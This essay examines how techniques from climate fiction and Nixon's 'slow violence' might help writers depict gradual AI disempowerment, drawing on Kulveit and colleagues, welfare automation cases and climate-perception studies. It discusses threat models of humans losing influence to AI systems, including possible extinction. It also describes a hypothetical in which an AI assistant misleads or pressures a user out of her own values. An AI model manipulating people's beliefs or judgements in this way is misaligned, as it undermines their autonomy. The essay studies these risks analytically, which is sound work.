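# Telling the story of gradual AI disempowerment: how far the lessons of climate fiction transfer

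## Gradual disempowerment and the problem of telling slow harm

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI systems take over the work and decisions that gave people that influence. This could happen without an AI rebellion or a single identifiable turning point. Climate fiction consists of novels, stories and films in which human-caused climate change shapes the plot or setting. Its writers have spent decades on a related problem: how to tell a story about harm that builds up too slowly for anyone to watch. Their lessons are a reasonable starting point for writing about gradual disempowerment or judging what others have written, but how far those lessons carry over depends on how alike the two harms are.

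### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea and gave it its best-known form in *Position*, after putting a first version online in January of that year. Because it is a position paper, they reason from incentives and do not claim to have measured a decline. Accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve an abrupt takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens if there is no such takeover and AI just keeps getting better at the things people do.

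"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is that people have some explicit control over them, since they can vote a government out or buy from someone else. The second, which gets less attention, is that institutions need human labour and thought to run. A government that lives on income tax collects less when workers are sick, illiterate or on strike, so it has a reason to look after them even without goodwill. An army of citizens can refuse an order. Even a song or a belief spreads only if people like it enough to pass it on.

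AI removes the need for human workers, and competition pushes firms to replace them. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this pressure with an invented hammer factory. The owner has known the workers' families for years and does not want to fire anyone. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it, so the owner must buy robots too or close. If every firm in every trade faced the same choice, people could lose their place in the economy without anyone wanting that to happen. Kulveit and his co-authors write that the process also requires no "deliberate scheme or powergrab" by the AI systems.

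People could not simply use their votes and money to stop this, because the power of both depends on people being needed, and they no longer are. Most people spend what they earn, so a person without a wage has less say in what firms produce. The link is looser for votes. Kulveit told CBS News that states which no longer need their citizens for taxes and armies are less likely to be democratic. He compared them with oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because most of their citizens do not contribute to their revenue. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The argument therefore gives stronger grounds for thinking that a state could neglect its citizens than for thinking that it would.

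Losses in one field also make losses in the others more likely. Firms that earn money without workers can spend it on lobbying and media, and a parliament under that influence is less likely to tax automation or slow it down. People who get their news, advice and company from AI systems may come to find this normal, and then few would demand a parliament that acts differently. The argument differs from an ordinary worry about jobs because the state, which might otherwise repair the economic damage, is losing its reasons to do so at the same time.

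Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend will not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment, and that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. They think it would be global and permanent and could plausibly end in extinction, since people need a lot of land, energy and food, and something else might outbid them for these resources. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* records disagreement over how serious the problem is and how it relates to other worries about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios directly.

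Imagine a town office that pays housing and disability benefits. In the first year, an AI system sorts the post. A few years later, it drafts the decisions and caseworkers sign them. By the tenth year, it makes the decisions, and the one remaining officer approves whatever comes up on the screen. Throughout, service gets faster and more accurate, and the council saves money. Claimants who used to wait six weeks get an answer the same afternoon. Nobody ever takes anything away from them. But in the first year, a claimant could argue with a person who had the power to change the decision, and the town could not have paid anyone's rent without a roomful of residents who understood the rules. By the tenth year, no claimant can change a decision, the town no longer needs its caseworkers, and nobody could run the office without the system. These are at least three different losses, and a writer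 could tell a different story about each.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks while they stay comfortable or even grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs, or no longer understand the systems they live under.

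Relative disempowerment can happen while people grow richer. Suppose that over some decades the income of ordinary people doubles while the economy as a whole grows twentyfold. Their share of total income falls to a tenth of what it was, and firms seeking revenue will mostly look for it elsewhere. A person living through those decades would notice her higher income every time she went shopping, but she would have to consult national accounts to see how far ordinary people's share had fallen. Kulveit and colleagues expect visible prosperity to mask the relative loss in this way.

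*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilization goes. The loss is permanent only if people have neither that influence nor any realistic means of regaining it. Formal authority could survive even then, with elections still held and officials still signing documents. The paper uses a scale of effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledges that such a number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, and that somebody must first judge which forms of influence matter. It also warns that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, a distinction storytellers should take seriously. We all depend on the water company, for example, but few of us would say it rules us.

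*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes three ways people might lose influence over decisions while the formal procedures stay in place. In the model, a decision is made by a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle the matter. Fewer humans may sit in such groups, AI systems may come to count as members, or AI may choose which options reach the humans who still decide. In the benefits office, the first would be caseworkers leaving, the second would be a claim needing the system's score to pass, and the third would be an officer choosing freely between the two outcomes on her screen and never learning that another exists. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the membership of these coalitions over long periods, because in gradual disempowerment "no single change appears catastrophic".

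Boudreaux went further in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He said the loss might not feel like a loss and could come as a convenience or a relief. He called the control of options practically invisible, since people do not know about the choices they have lost. This makes the harm harder for a novelist to describe than a flooded street.

### Slow violence

Environmental writers have also had to write about harm that people cannot easily see. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, the literary scholar Rob Nixon (2011) coined the term "slow violence" for harm that happens gradually and out of sight, with delayed damage that spreads across time and space. People typically do not regard it as violence, which they think of as a sudden event in one place. Examples include climate change, deforestation, drifting toxins and the radioactive remains of war.

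Nixon opens with a confidential 1991 World Bank memo in which Lawrence Summers made the economic case for moving dirty industries and toxic waste to the poorest countries. Nixon observes that people would have recognised violence at once if Summers had proposed invading Africa with weapons of mass destruction. A proposal that would cause similar harm over decades, through the groundwater, could pass for an argument about efficiency.

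These disasters are hard to write about because they "star nobody". A poison that builds up over forty years doesn't hold an audience the way a burning tower or a tsunami does, and its casualties often come a generation late, among poor people whom nobody is counting. Nixon's most telling example is Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. A 2003 New York Times editorial gave the number of people the United States had killed "during our dozen years there", a phrase that leaves out the people still dying from the spraying. In a study from the year before, the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter had found dioxin in the blood of people in Bien Hoa at 135 times the level in Hanoi, which is far north of the sprayed area. The sick include thousands of children born decades after the war.

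Delay also does damage because, by the time anyone falls ill, people have forgotten the act that caused it. In an interview with Social Text (2011), Nixon added that those responsible can count on this forgetting and build it into their business plans. He also described what he called the paradox of the long-term emergency, in which we deal with immediate emergencies first and tell ourselves that the slow one can wait, even though it compounds in the meantime.

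Nixon's remedy is partly literary. Writers have to find symbols that make a shapeless calamity concrete, and then narrative forms that make those symbols urgent. Most of the writers he studies did this outside climate fiction. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides, Ken Saro-Wiwa campaigned in Nigeria, and Arundhati Roy opposed the dams on the Narmada River. Nixon insisted on including memoirs, essays and manifestos along with novels. His book is therefore evidence about environmental writing in general. Applying it to climate novels takes an inference, but a small one, because climate change is an example he returns to throughout.

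In *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, Teo (2025) applies Nixon's term "slow violence" to the way AI wears down the foundations of human rights, for instance when a person harmed by an AI system can neither understand what happened nor hold anyone to account. This harm resembles the cases Nixon describes, but in those cases somebody eventually sickens, starves or loses a home, even if nobody records it. Relative disempowerment may never harm anyone in these ways.

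### Five things climate stories do

Climate writers have responded to Nixon's problem with a range of techniques, five of which matter for the comparison with AI. The list below, compiled for this report, pairs each technique with the condition it relies on.

| What the story does | What has to be true for this to work |
|---|---|
| Shows a sign | The harm leaves a trace that a character or reader can perceive |
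| Relies on the reader to recognise harm | Drowning and hunger need no argument |
| Gives a witness | Someone affected can still notice and speak |
| Traces a cause | Acts link to harm through something measurable |
| Shapes time towards an ending | The slow change issues in events |

Signs are the most familiar, and *Ice, Fire and Flood*, a scholarly pre-history of climate fiction, has three of them in its title. It also cites the projections that make the subject hard to dramatise, which are between 0.3 and 4.8 degrees of warming and between 26 and 82 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of this century. Hardly anyone can feel 0.3 degrees of warming, but anyone can picture water coming under a kitchen door. Higher seas do flood kitchens, so the flood is part of the harm as well as a symbol of it.

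Readers so obviously see the flood as bad that relying on their reaction hardly looks like a technique. But environmental writers have not always been able to assume that readers saw any danger. Nixon points out that in 1961 Frantz Fanon, writing against colonial rule, used a spray gun full of the insecticide DDT as an image of liberation. Carson's *Silent Spring*, which brought the casualties of DDT to a wide public, came out a year later. Carson had to establish that DDT killed, but she could assume that readers would see those deaths as bad.

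The casualties of slow violence are the ones most likely to go unseen and uncounted, so Nixon's writers respond with testimony. Testimony requires that the harm leave the witness's judgement intact, as drought does. A farmer whose well has run dry may lack a public platform or a court that will listen, but he knows that the well is dry and that he wants water.

Cause is harder to show, since time separates the act from the injury. Climate writers can trace it through a measurable quantity, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. People burn fuel, the concentration rises (from about 310 parts per million in 1950 to about 380 some decades later, in figures that Nixon quotes) and the planet warms. A novelist can therefore connect a boardroom to a drowned street fifty years on, and a sceptical reader can check the connection. Many novelists leave it out. Oxford Political Review's *The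 Politics of Climate Fiction* (2025) complains that Jeff VanderMeer's *Annihilation*, like many other climate fictions, is oddly quiet about what brought the world to the brink. That omission is the novelist's choice, since the causal chain is there for any writer to use.

Nixon says that slow violence is open-ended and escapes tidy closure, which would seem to make a plot hard to end. Climate stories can still build towards an event, because the slow change repeatedly leads to storms, failed harvests and evacuations. The event need not be the end of the world. An essay in Reactor, a science fiction and fantasy magazine, favours novels set in the middle of an apocalypse, where a more or less functioning society copes with a continuing environmental crisis. One of its examples is Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, yet that book opens with a heatwave that kills on an enormous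 scale. Robinson can do without a final catastrophe because warming causes smaller ones that he can write about.

### When a technique transfers

A technique transfers when the condition that makes it work for climate change also holds for AI disempowerment. This does not depend on the quality of the climate novels or on the broad resemblance between the two slow harms. The figure of 135 from the Bien Hoa blood tests is convincing because dioxin stays in the body, where a laboratory can find it decades later. The same scene would not work for a poison that leaves no trace in the blood, because the test would find nothing.

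The rule needs to be applied separately to absolute and relative disempowerment, because a condition may hold for the first and fail for the second. The condition also has to hold for the harm the story is about, which a writer in search of drama can easily forget. If the system in the benefits office began killing claimants, the story would have a sign, a harm that every reader recognises, probably a witness, and an ending, but it would be about a murderous machine instead of gradual disempowerment. Where a condition fails, the writer needs another way to achieve the same effect, or a story that works without it.

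## Deciding which loss the story is about

A writer has to decide early which loss in the benefits office the story is about, because a scene about a clerk who must obey a machine adds little to a story about clerks nobody needs.

Research on AI risk often groups these losses together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for people handing key decisions to AI, AI decisions that reduce people's control, a feeling of disempowerment, and weakened thinking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "enfeeblement" for the erosion of both abilities and agency through overdependence on AI. These losses will often occur together, so broad categories suit a survey, but a novelist needs to tell them apart.

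The story could be about any of three losses, each of which can happen to someone without the other two. Loss of agency means people can no longer decide, refuse or change what happens to them. Falling relevance means institutions no longer need people's work, consent or judgement, and so have less reason to heed them. Comfortable dependence means people are content with a system they could not do without or could not correct.

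### The employee who has to sign

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. Reporters at the health news site STAT found that the company gave case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1% (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). On a twenty-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs (Online News Association, *Denied by AI*).

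A company spokesman told KFF Health News that naviHealth did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions and that its predictions were "estimates only". Both accounts of the target come from STAT's reporting, so they don't confirm each other. If the reporting is right, though, the denial matters little, because an estimate works as an instruction when an employee can lose her job over it.

Suppose a case manager at such a company thinks a discharge date is too early but signs off on it anyway because she has rent to pay. She has lost agency over the decision, but she has not become irrelevant, since the company still needs someone to handle the case. She is also not comfortably dependent on the system, because she dislikes it and could do the job without it.

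To show this, a scene needs a character whose refusal changes nothing. Obedience alone is not enough. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. Similarly, a case manager who signs forty discharge dates in a row may simply agree with all forty. The reader has to see her object to a date once, with good reason, and see the date stay the same.

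A novelist who mentions only that a clerk may reject a computer's result hasn't told the reader whether she is free to do so. Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into groups, which affected the help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that clerks could accept or reject the result. Although they all had this choice, many treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. Others used the result as one part of their own assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, attributes such differences to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology.

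The climate loss closest to lost agency is forced relocation. Islanders may know exactly why the sea is rising and vote unanimously to stay, but the vote will not save the island. Lost agency at work is easier to dramatise in one respect, because somebody at the company could have approved three more days.

### The pensioner nobody needs

A seventy-five-year-old retired bus driver owns her flat and lives on her savings. She votes, spends her money as she likes and argues with her doctor. No employer wants her labour, no army would take her, and she pays little tax. She has lost relevance, but she can still decide and refuse, and she could leave any system she relies on.

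Her position is fairly safe today, partly because governments still need younger workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Gradual disempowerment would put almost everyone in her position at once. If people then depended on state support instead of savings, the state would also gain economic leverage over them, as Kulveit and colleagues point out.

*Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes people who lose power because nobody needs them from people whom someone restricts or manipulates. The first kind of loss does not technically limit what anyone may do, so it is hard to show. A scene of the bus driver voting cannot show it, because a single vote rarely decided anything. The scene has to show the people who used to need her. In one chapter, ministers want to close a bus route, but they postpone the closure after somebody asks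 what the pensioners will do. Ten years later, they discuss another route and nobody asks about the pensioners.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a more vivid cultural example. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider distribution than earlier generations had, and some of their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, yet these cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture might similarly flourish beside AI culture while having less and less influence on the direction of society as a whole. The comparison fits the outcome better than the route to it, since Indigenous peoples lost their position through conquest and dispossession, which were neither pleasant nor hard to see. Still, a writer could depict a festival that draws more artists and bigger crowds every year, in a country whose government no longer cares what the artists sing about.

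A partial parallel from climate change is a village that officials decide is not worth a sea wall. The villagers keep their votes and property, but the government has compared the cost of the wall with the cost of losing the village. In that story the sea eventually reaches the village, while nothing comparable has to happen to the bus driver.

### The patient with a pacemaker

A man with a pacemaker can be comfortably dependent on it without having lost agency or relevance. His heart cannot keep its rhythm without the device, and he has no idea how to correct its software, but he is delighted with it and forgets for weeks that it is there. When the battery runs down, he can switch to another maker's device. He can also ask the clinic to change the settings, and his doctors need his consent before they do.

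His ignorance of the software does not mean he lacks agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of the infrastructure they use. His agency depends on what he could do if he became unhappy. If only one company made pacemakers, it changed the settings remotely without asking, and no surgeon would take the device out, he might be just as content as before, but he would have lost agency.

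A scene of comfortable dependence therefore has to show the comfort and whether there is a way out. The patient need not want to leave. A neighbour might want to, or the patient might idly ask at a check-up what other models there are and find that the nurse doesn't understand the question.

This resembles a cause of climate change more than any of its harms, since people rely on cars and gas boilers and mostly like them. The closest climate loss is probably in a desert city where people need air conditioning to survive the summer. They are comfortable, but with every hotter year they have less chance of managing without it. A climate writer can make readers understand this at once by cutting the power for one night. A writer about AI can stage an outage too, but it would only show that people need the system, not that they had lost anything while it was working.

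### Situational disempowerment

Lost agency, falling relevance and comfortable dependence all concern a person's relation to a system or an institution. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define a loss that can happen within one conversation, because they wanted something they could look for in single chats with an AI assistant. On their definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic to her values, or her actions do not fit those values. They define values as the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. A prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his circumstances and acts from his own values within them.

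They illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might give her false beliefs by convincing her that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. She might instead know what the forest is, but come under pressure during the conversation, without noticing it, until she puts economic needs above environmental protection, a judgement that would not be her own. Or she might know and value the forest, but run short of time and ask the AI to draft her public comment. If she submits a draft that misstates her position, she has acted against her values even though she understands and judges the matter correctly.

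Sharma and colleagues add that the errors about facts and values could run the other way. A woman is just as disempowered if an assistant persuades her that worthless scrub is a precious forest, even if she then helps to save it. A novelist with environmental sympathies could easily get this wrong by using the felled trees as proof that the woman lost her judgement, when they might have come down because she thought it over and preferred the houses.

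Losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering either. A navigator who has GPS may forget how to steer by the stars. Sharma and colleagues accept that she has changed her behaviour and lost a skill, but they do not think she is less empowered, presumably because she still knows where she is and can go where she wants. A lost skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to perceive the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on her values.

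This distinction is useful because stories about technology so often treat forgetting as a tragedy in itself. A benefits caseworker who forgets how to work out a housing allowance by hand is like the navigator. But if she can no longer tell that a claimant is too frightened of her husband to answer truthfully, the caseworker has lost something she needed to understand the claimant's situation.

But the definition applies to one person at a time. If no navigator in a country could steer without satellites, each might be as empowered as before, but the country would still have a problem.

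### Showing one person's loss and meaning everyone's

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with collective loss, the kind a country suffers. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the Sharma paper, which describes this loss as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the individual one. As AI displaces people from the economy and the state, they have fewer actions available there that could express their values.

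Either loss can occur without the other. The retired bus driver may be well informed, know her own values and vote accordingly, which makes her situationally empowered in a country that no longer depends on her. Sharma and colleagues give a similar case of someone who values lasting friendships, understands the people around her and makes an effort, but whose friends move away or have other priorities. Conversely, a man who sends love letters exactly as an assistant wrote them, a pattern Sharma and colleagues found in their usage data, may be disempowered while people still run every parliament and newspaper.

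The individual loss could also lead to the collective one. Sharma and colleagues expect that people working alone will have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members act on values that are not really their own, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing it.

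A story can use one person's loss to stand for everyone's, but readers won't make the connection unaided. They will probably read the story of the man and his letters as one about a lonely man who should put his phone away. If the writer means the collective loss, putting the phone away has to fail. The man could write the next letter himself, badly and sincerely, but the woman's own assistant sorts her post and places his letter below thirty more fluent ones. A writer can test a draft by asking whether the loss would end if this one character behaved differently, because that would make it a story about the character.

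A story can also show the collective loss through a character who is still empowered herself. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still officially make the decisions but turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Once the reader has seen both parties do this, the bus driver can study the manifestos, walk to the polling station in the rain and vote for exactly what she believes in, and only the reader will know how little depends on her vote.

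Stories about tyranny are a less reliable model than they seem. The secret police in a surveillance novel take agency from individuals, but people are still in charge. Bales uses the word disenfranchisement for humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation, and he counts even a single human dictator's whims as human influence. *Human empowerment in an AI society* raises the possibility of a trade-off in which a powerful central authority keeps humans in control overall but disempowers individuals and groups. A novel about a harsh government that bans AI from public office could therefore show a great deal of individual loss and very little gradual disempowerment.

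### The benefits office over ten years

The benefits office is an invented example, and so are its figures.

| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided by a person | 100% | 5% |
| Staff | 40 | 2 |
| Average wait for a decision | 30 days | 1 hour |
| Claimants satisfied with the service | 60% | 90% |
| Appeals heard by a person | 50 a week | None since year 8 |

The share of claims that a person decides falls by nine or ten percentage points a year, so no single year looks like the turning point. The law requires an officer to sign the last 5% of claims, but the system recommends an answer to these as well, and the officer approves it. From year 8, a claimant who objects gets a second calculation instead of a hearing.

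Parts of this have already happened in Trelleborg, a Swedish city of 40,000 people, which in 2017 became the country's first municipality to let software decide claims for financial aid. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation* (2020) reports that decisions that could once take two days took less than a minute. An account published by the OECD says handling times fell from ten days to one, so the two sources may be measuring different things. The Eticas Foundation reports that the number of caseworkers fell from 11 to 3. But first-time applicants still met a caseworker, the software passed a claim to a person if circumstances had changed significantly, and it handled only about a third of repeat applications. Trelleborg makes the invented office's speed and staff cuts believable, but it is not a precedent for the near-disappearance of human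 judgement.

The claimant in the invented office mainly loses agency, since after year 8 there is no officer she could persuade with a doctor's letter. She also loses an ally, because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes, when organisations delegate decisions to AI, people lose the insiders who used judgement on their behalf. A good caseworker would have noticed that she had ticked the wrong box and phoned her before there was anything to appeal. If she is among the satisfied 90%, she is also comfortably dependent. Her relevance falls least, because the office never needed her labour. It did need her account of her life, but that need can shrink too. Trelleborg's software, for example, looked up applicants' tax, income and student-loan records in a database that drew on seven agencies.

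What the caseworkers lose depends on whether they leave or stay. The thirty-eight who leave have become irrelevant to the office, though they may find other work and live as freely as before. The office still needs the signature of the officer who stays, but she cannot withhold it.

A real dispute shows how agency can depend on relevance. AlgorithmWatch reports that when the Swedish town of Kungsbacka introduced Trelleborg's model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. They doubted that automated decisions were legal and feared that they would no longer get the whole picture of a family, including the welfare of its children. Some later returned, and by early 2020 the town had not introduced full automation. The report does not establish that the resignations were the reason, but they did leave the town short of people it needed. In the invented office, by contrast, if one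 of the last two employees resigned, the system would go on deciding 95% of claims without her.

The town becomes comfortably dependent. The council formally keeps its agency because it can cancel the contract at any time, but it would then have to find and train dozens of people while claimants waited for their rent. The town's residents also matter less to how it is governed, because the council no longer needs forty people who know the rules and can apply a harsh one leniently. Kulveit and colleagues count this sort of discretion among the things that keep states tied to human needs. The town's loss comes closest to what they mean by gradual disempowerment, because it would remain even if every claimant were satisfied and every former caseworker had found a better job.

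## Finding signs a reader can see

In the invented benefits office, the town has lost something that satisfied claimants would never think to mention. A novelist who wants readers to notice the loss needs a sign of it. Climate writers can use physical signs such as heat, water and dead animals, but in three well-known passages of environmental writing, the writers still had to work hard to show readers what such things meant.

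### Heat, butterflies and silence

Kim Stanley Robinson opens *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) at six in the morning in an ordinary town in Uttar Pradesh, India. Frank May, an aid worker from Florida, wakes soaked in sweat. His phone shows 38 degrees Celsius and about 35% humidity. Few readers could tell from those two numbers whether a person would survive the day, so Robinson soon turns to signs anyone can understand. Somebody on the roof across the street is not waking up. The hum of air conditioners stops all over town. Frank puts his arm into the lake up to the elbow and can hardly tell whether the water is cooler than his body. Two dawns later, he raises his head from the lake and sees that everyone around him is dead.

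Any reader can see that as harm, but the bodies show only that the heat was deadly, and there were deadly heatwaves before anyone burned coal. Robinson has to compare this one with the past to make it a sign of climate change. Frank reflects that a few years earlier, that combination of heat and humidity would have been among the worst ever recorded, and adds, "Now just a Wednesday morning." The reader learns that the climate has changed and that people have got used to it, which a temperature reading alone could not show.

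The sign is more ambiguous in Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* (2012). In the first chapter, Dellarobia Turnbow, a young mother in rural Tennessee, is walking up a mountain to begin an affair and has left her glasses at home out of vanity. She sees bristly clumps hanging from the fir trees and takes them for a fungus. Then the sun comes out and the whole valley seems to be on fire, but without smoke or noise. She decides that the sight is meant for her and goes home to her children.

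The clumps are millions of monarch butterflies, which should be spending the winter in Mexico. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Flight Behavior*, the community immediately calls them a miracle, and Dellarobia's in-laws, who are short of money, can look forward to a profitable tourist season. A visiting research team then works out that pollution and climate change have driven the butterflies off course, according to Michigan Public's 2012 review, and that they may not survive the cold so far north. Kingsolver said in Audubon's interview *Barbara Kingsolver and Butterflies* that she wanted an event that would look like a disaster to people with biological training and a beautiful miracle to everyone else.

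The same chapter contains plainer signs. It has rained since summer, the neighbour's new orchard is dying, and a hillside of trees has slid down near Great Lick. Dellarobia's husband has told her that milder winters are bringing in new pests. She notices all this, grumbles about it and walks on, but she stops for the butterflies because they are new and beautiful.

Critics disagree about how well the butterflies work as a sign. Lloyd and Rapson (2017), in *'Family territory' to the 'circumference of the earth'*, argue that the butterflies connect one farm with the whole planet. They point to a scene in which Dellarobia takes butterflies home in pillowcases, to hang on a clothesline in the house. At the end of the day, she and her small son are to count the living and the dead so that the scientists can estimate mortality. The critic Timothy Clark, whom they quote, doubts that such a novel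 can do much, because human drama draws readers in so much more easily than environmental drama. A reader could finish *Flight Behavior* remembering the marriage better than the monarchs. The count at least makes it hard to keep believing in a miracle, since it shows which butterflies have died.

In *Silent Spring*, Carson (1962) uses an absence as the sign. Her opening fable first fills an American town with birds, because readers cannot miss birds they have never heard. The birds crowd the roadsides in winter to eat berries, and people travel great distances to watch the migrations. Then the town has "a spring without voices". The backyard feeding stations are empty, and the few birds left tremble and cannot fly. The gutters hold patches of a white powder that fell on the roofs some weeks before.

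Carson then admits that the town does not exist. She knew of no community that had suffered all of these misfortunes, though each had happened somewhere. She combined damage from many places into one town and one spring so that readers could imagine a silent morning instead of a decline too scattered for anyone to hear. The admission does little to weaken the fable, and it lets readers know which part she invented.

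### Does climate harm show itself?

Climate harm seems easier to notice than a loss of influence, but a man whose kitchen floods does not necessarily connect the water to climate change. If people did make that connection, living through extreme weather should make them worry more about the climate. Researchers have looked for this effect, with mixed results.

Some of the confusion comes from how researchers define extreme weather. In an analysis hosted by the University at Buffalo, researchers matched survey answers to daily weather at each respondent's home address. They ran the same analysis with 34 definitions of extreme weather, all used in earlier studies. Under 31 of them, extreme weather had no significant effect on support for stricter climate policy. Support was slightly higher under two definitions and slightly lower under one. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce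 one or two significant results in 34 independent tests, so three conflicting results are weak evidence of an effect. A researcher who tried only one definition could have reported more support, less support or no significant effect, depending on the definition.

*Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026) used a long-running survey of British households to compare people whose interviews happened to fall around a spell of unusual heat. Extreme heat raised concern about the climate by about 3% of the average, and the effect faded within two to three months. Sustained exposure over several years lowered concern. These results fit Robinson's Wednesday morning rather well, although Sansone measured temperature anomalies in Britain and Robinson writes about people who are dying.

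The evidence from Australia is more encouraging. *Ten Years of Extreme Weather Events and Their Influence on Climate Beliefs* (Ghasemi, Malavasi and colleagues, 2025) compared postcodes between 2013 and 2022. Belief in climate change was stronger in places with larger long-term departures from normal temperatures. It was also stronger in places more exposed to disasters, which had more votes for the Greens as well. Comparisons between postcodes cannot show which residents changed their minds, but a decade of data can pick up changes that a survey after one hot week would miss.

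People's existing beliefs also matter. *Studying extreme events*, a 2024 review, found that disasters often seem to reinforce people's opinions instead of changing them. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) studied 71,922 people in 68 countries and found that those who linked extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policy. The University of Hamburg's *Linking climate and extreme weather* concludes from this and a second study that everything depends on making that connection. Causation could partly run the other way, because someone who already wants a carbon tax may be more likely to blame climate change for a storm.

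So a flood helps a climate writer less than a writer about AI might think, because people can misread it, forget it or fit it to what they already thought. But the man in the wet kitchen does know that something is wrong, and a climate writer can build on that. A claimant whose rent arrives on the same afternoon has no similar sense of something wrong for a writer about AI to build on.

### The lake that stopped freezing

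Many people never see a flood, and gradual warming is easier to overlook. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) cites a survey in which many Floridians could not detect how temperatures had risen over five years. Politics and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the temperatures did. The team's experiments tested whether the same slow change looks more serious when people see it as a series of yes-or-no events.

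The researchers recruited 799 Americans and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the local lake. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The frozen lake is a binary sign, meaning one with two states that stands for a gradual change. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with the same correlation over time, so that neither group saw a stronger trend.

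After excluding people who failed an attention check or hardly looked at the graph, the researchers had 766 answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the temperature group rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average and the lake group at 7.5, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (d = 0.40). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group roughly 61 times in 100. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though only the temperature group had seen any temperatures. The main result held up in a replication and in a further experiment that added a trend line to the temperature graph.

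In a second experiment, with 398 recruits, the researchers asked whether people saw a sudden change in the data. Both kinds of graph showed a steady underlying trend with no sudden change, but 56% of the temperature group and 73% of the lake group thought they saw one. The lake group also agreed more closely on when it happened. People who saw a sudden change rated the effect of climate change higher than those who didn't (7.65 versus 6.7).

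To explain the illusion, Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that looks for the year in which a pattern changed. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(change in year i | data) ∝ P(data | change in year i) × P(change in year i)

The last term is the probability, before looking at any data, that the change came in year i. The researchers made it equal for every year, so the result depends on how well the data fit one pattern before year i and another afterwards. For the lake, a pattern is the chance of freezing in any given winter. For temperature, it is a bell curve with a fixed spread and an average that can change.

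The difference comes from the spread in the temperatures. If winter temperatures vary by several degrees, a run of slightly warmer winters still fits the old average fairly well, so no year stands out. The lake data have no separate spread to account for a run of winters without ice, so the model can fit them only by lowering the chance of freezing, and its probabilities cluster around particular years. When the researchers set the temperature variation in the model much lower than it really was, the model found sharper changes in the temperature data too.

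The researchers call the model optimal and suggest that the illusion may be inherent in binary data. But the model includes only sudden changes, and a reasoner who also considered a steady decline might do better. The model therefore explains why the lake data are misleading, but it doesn't show that everyone must be misled by them.

The illusion doesn't explain the whole effect either. Among people who saw a sudden change, the lake group still gave higher ratings than the temperature group (7.95 against 7.21). Sympathy for the skaters could explain some of that difference. The researchers tested this with 200 people by replacing "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F". The emotional labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but people responded similarly to both versions when it was clear.

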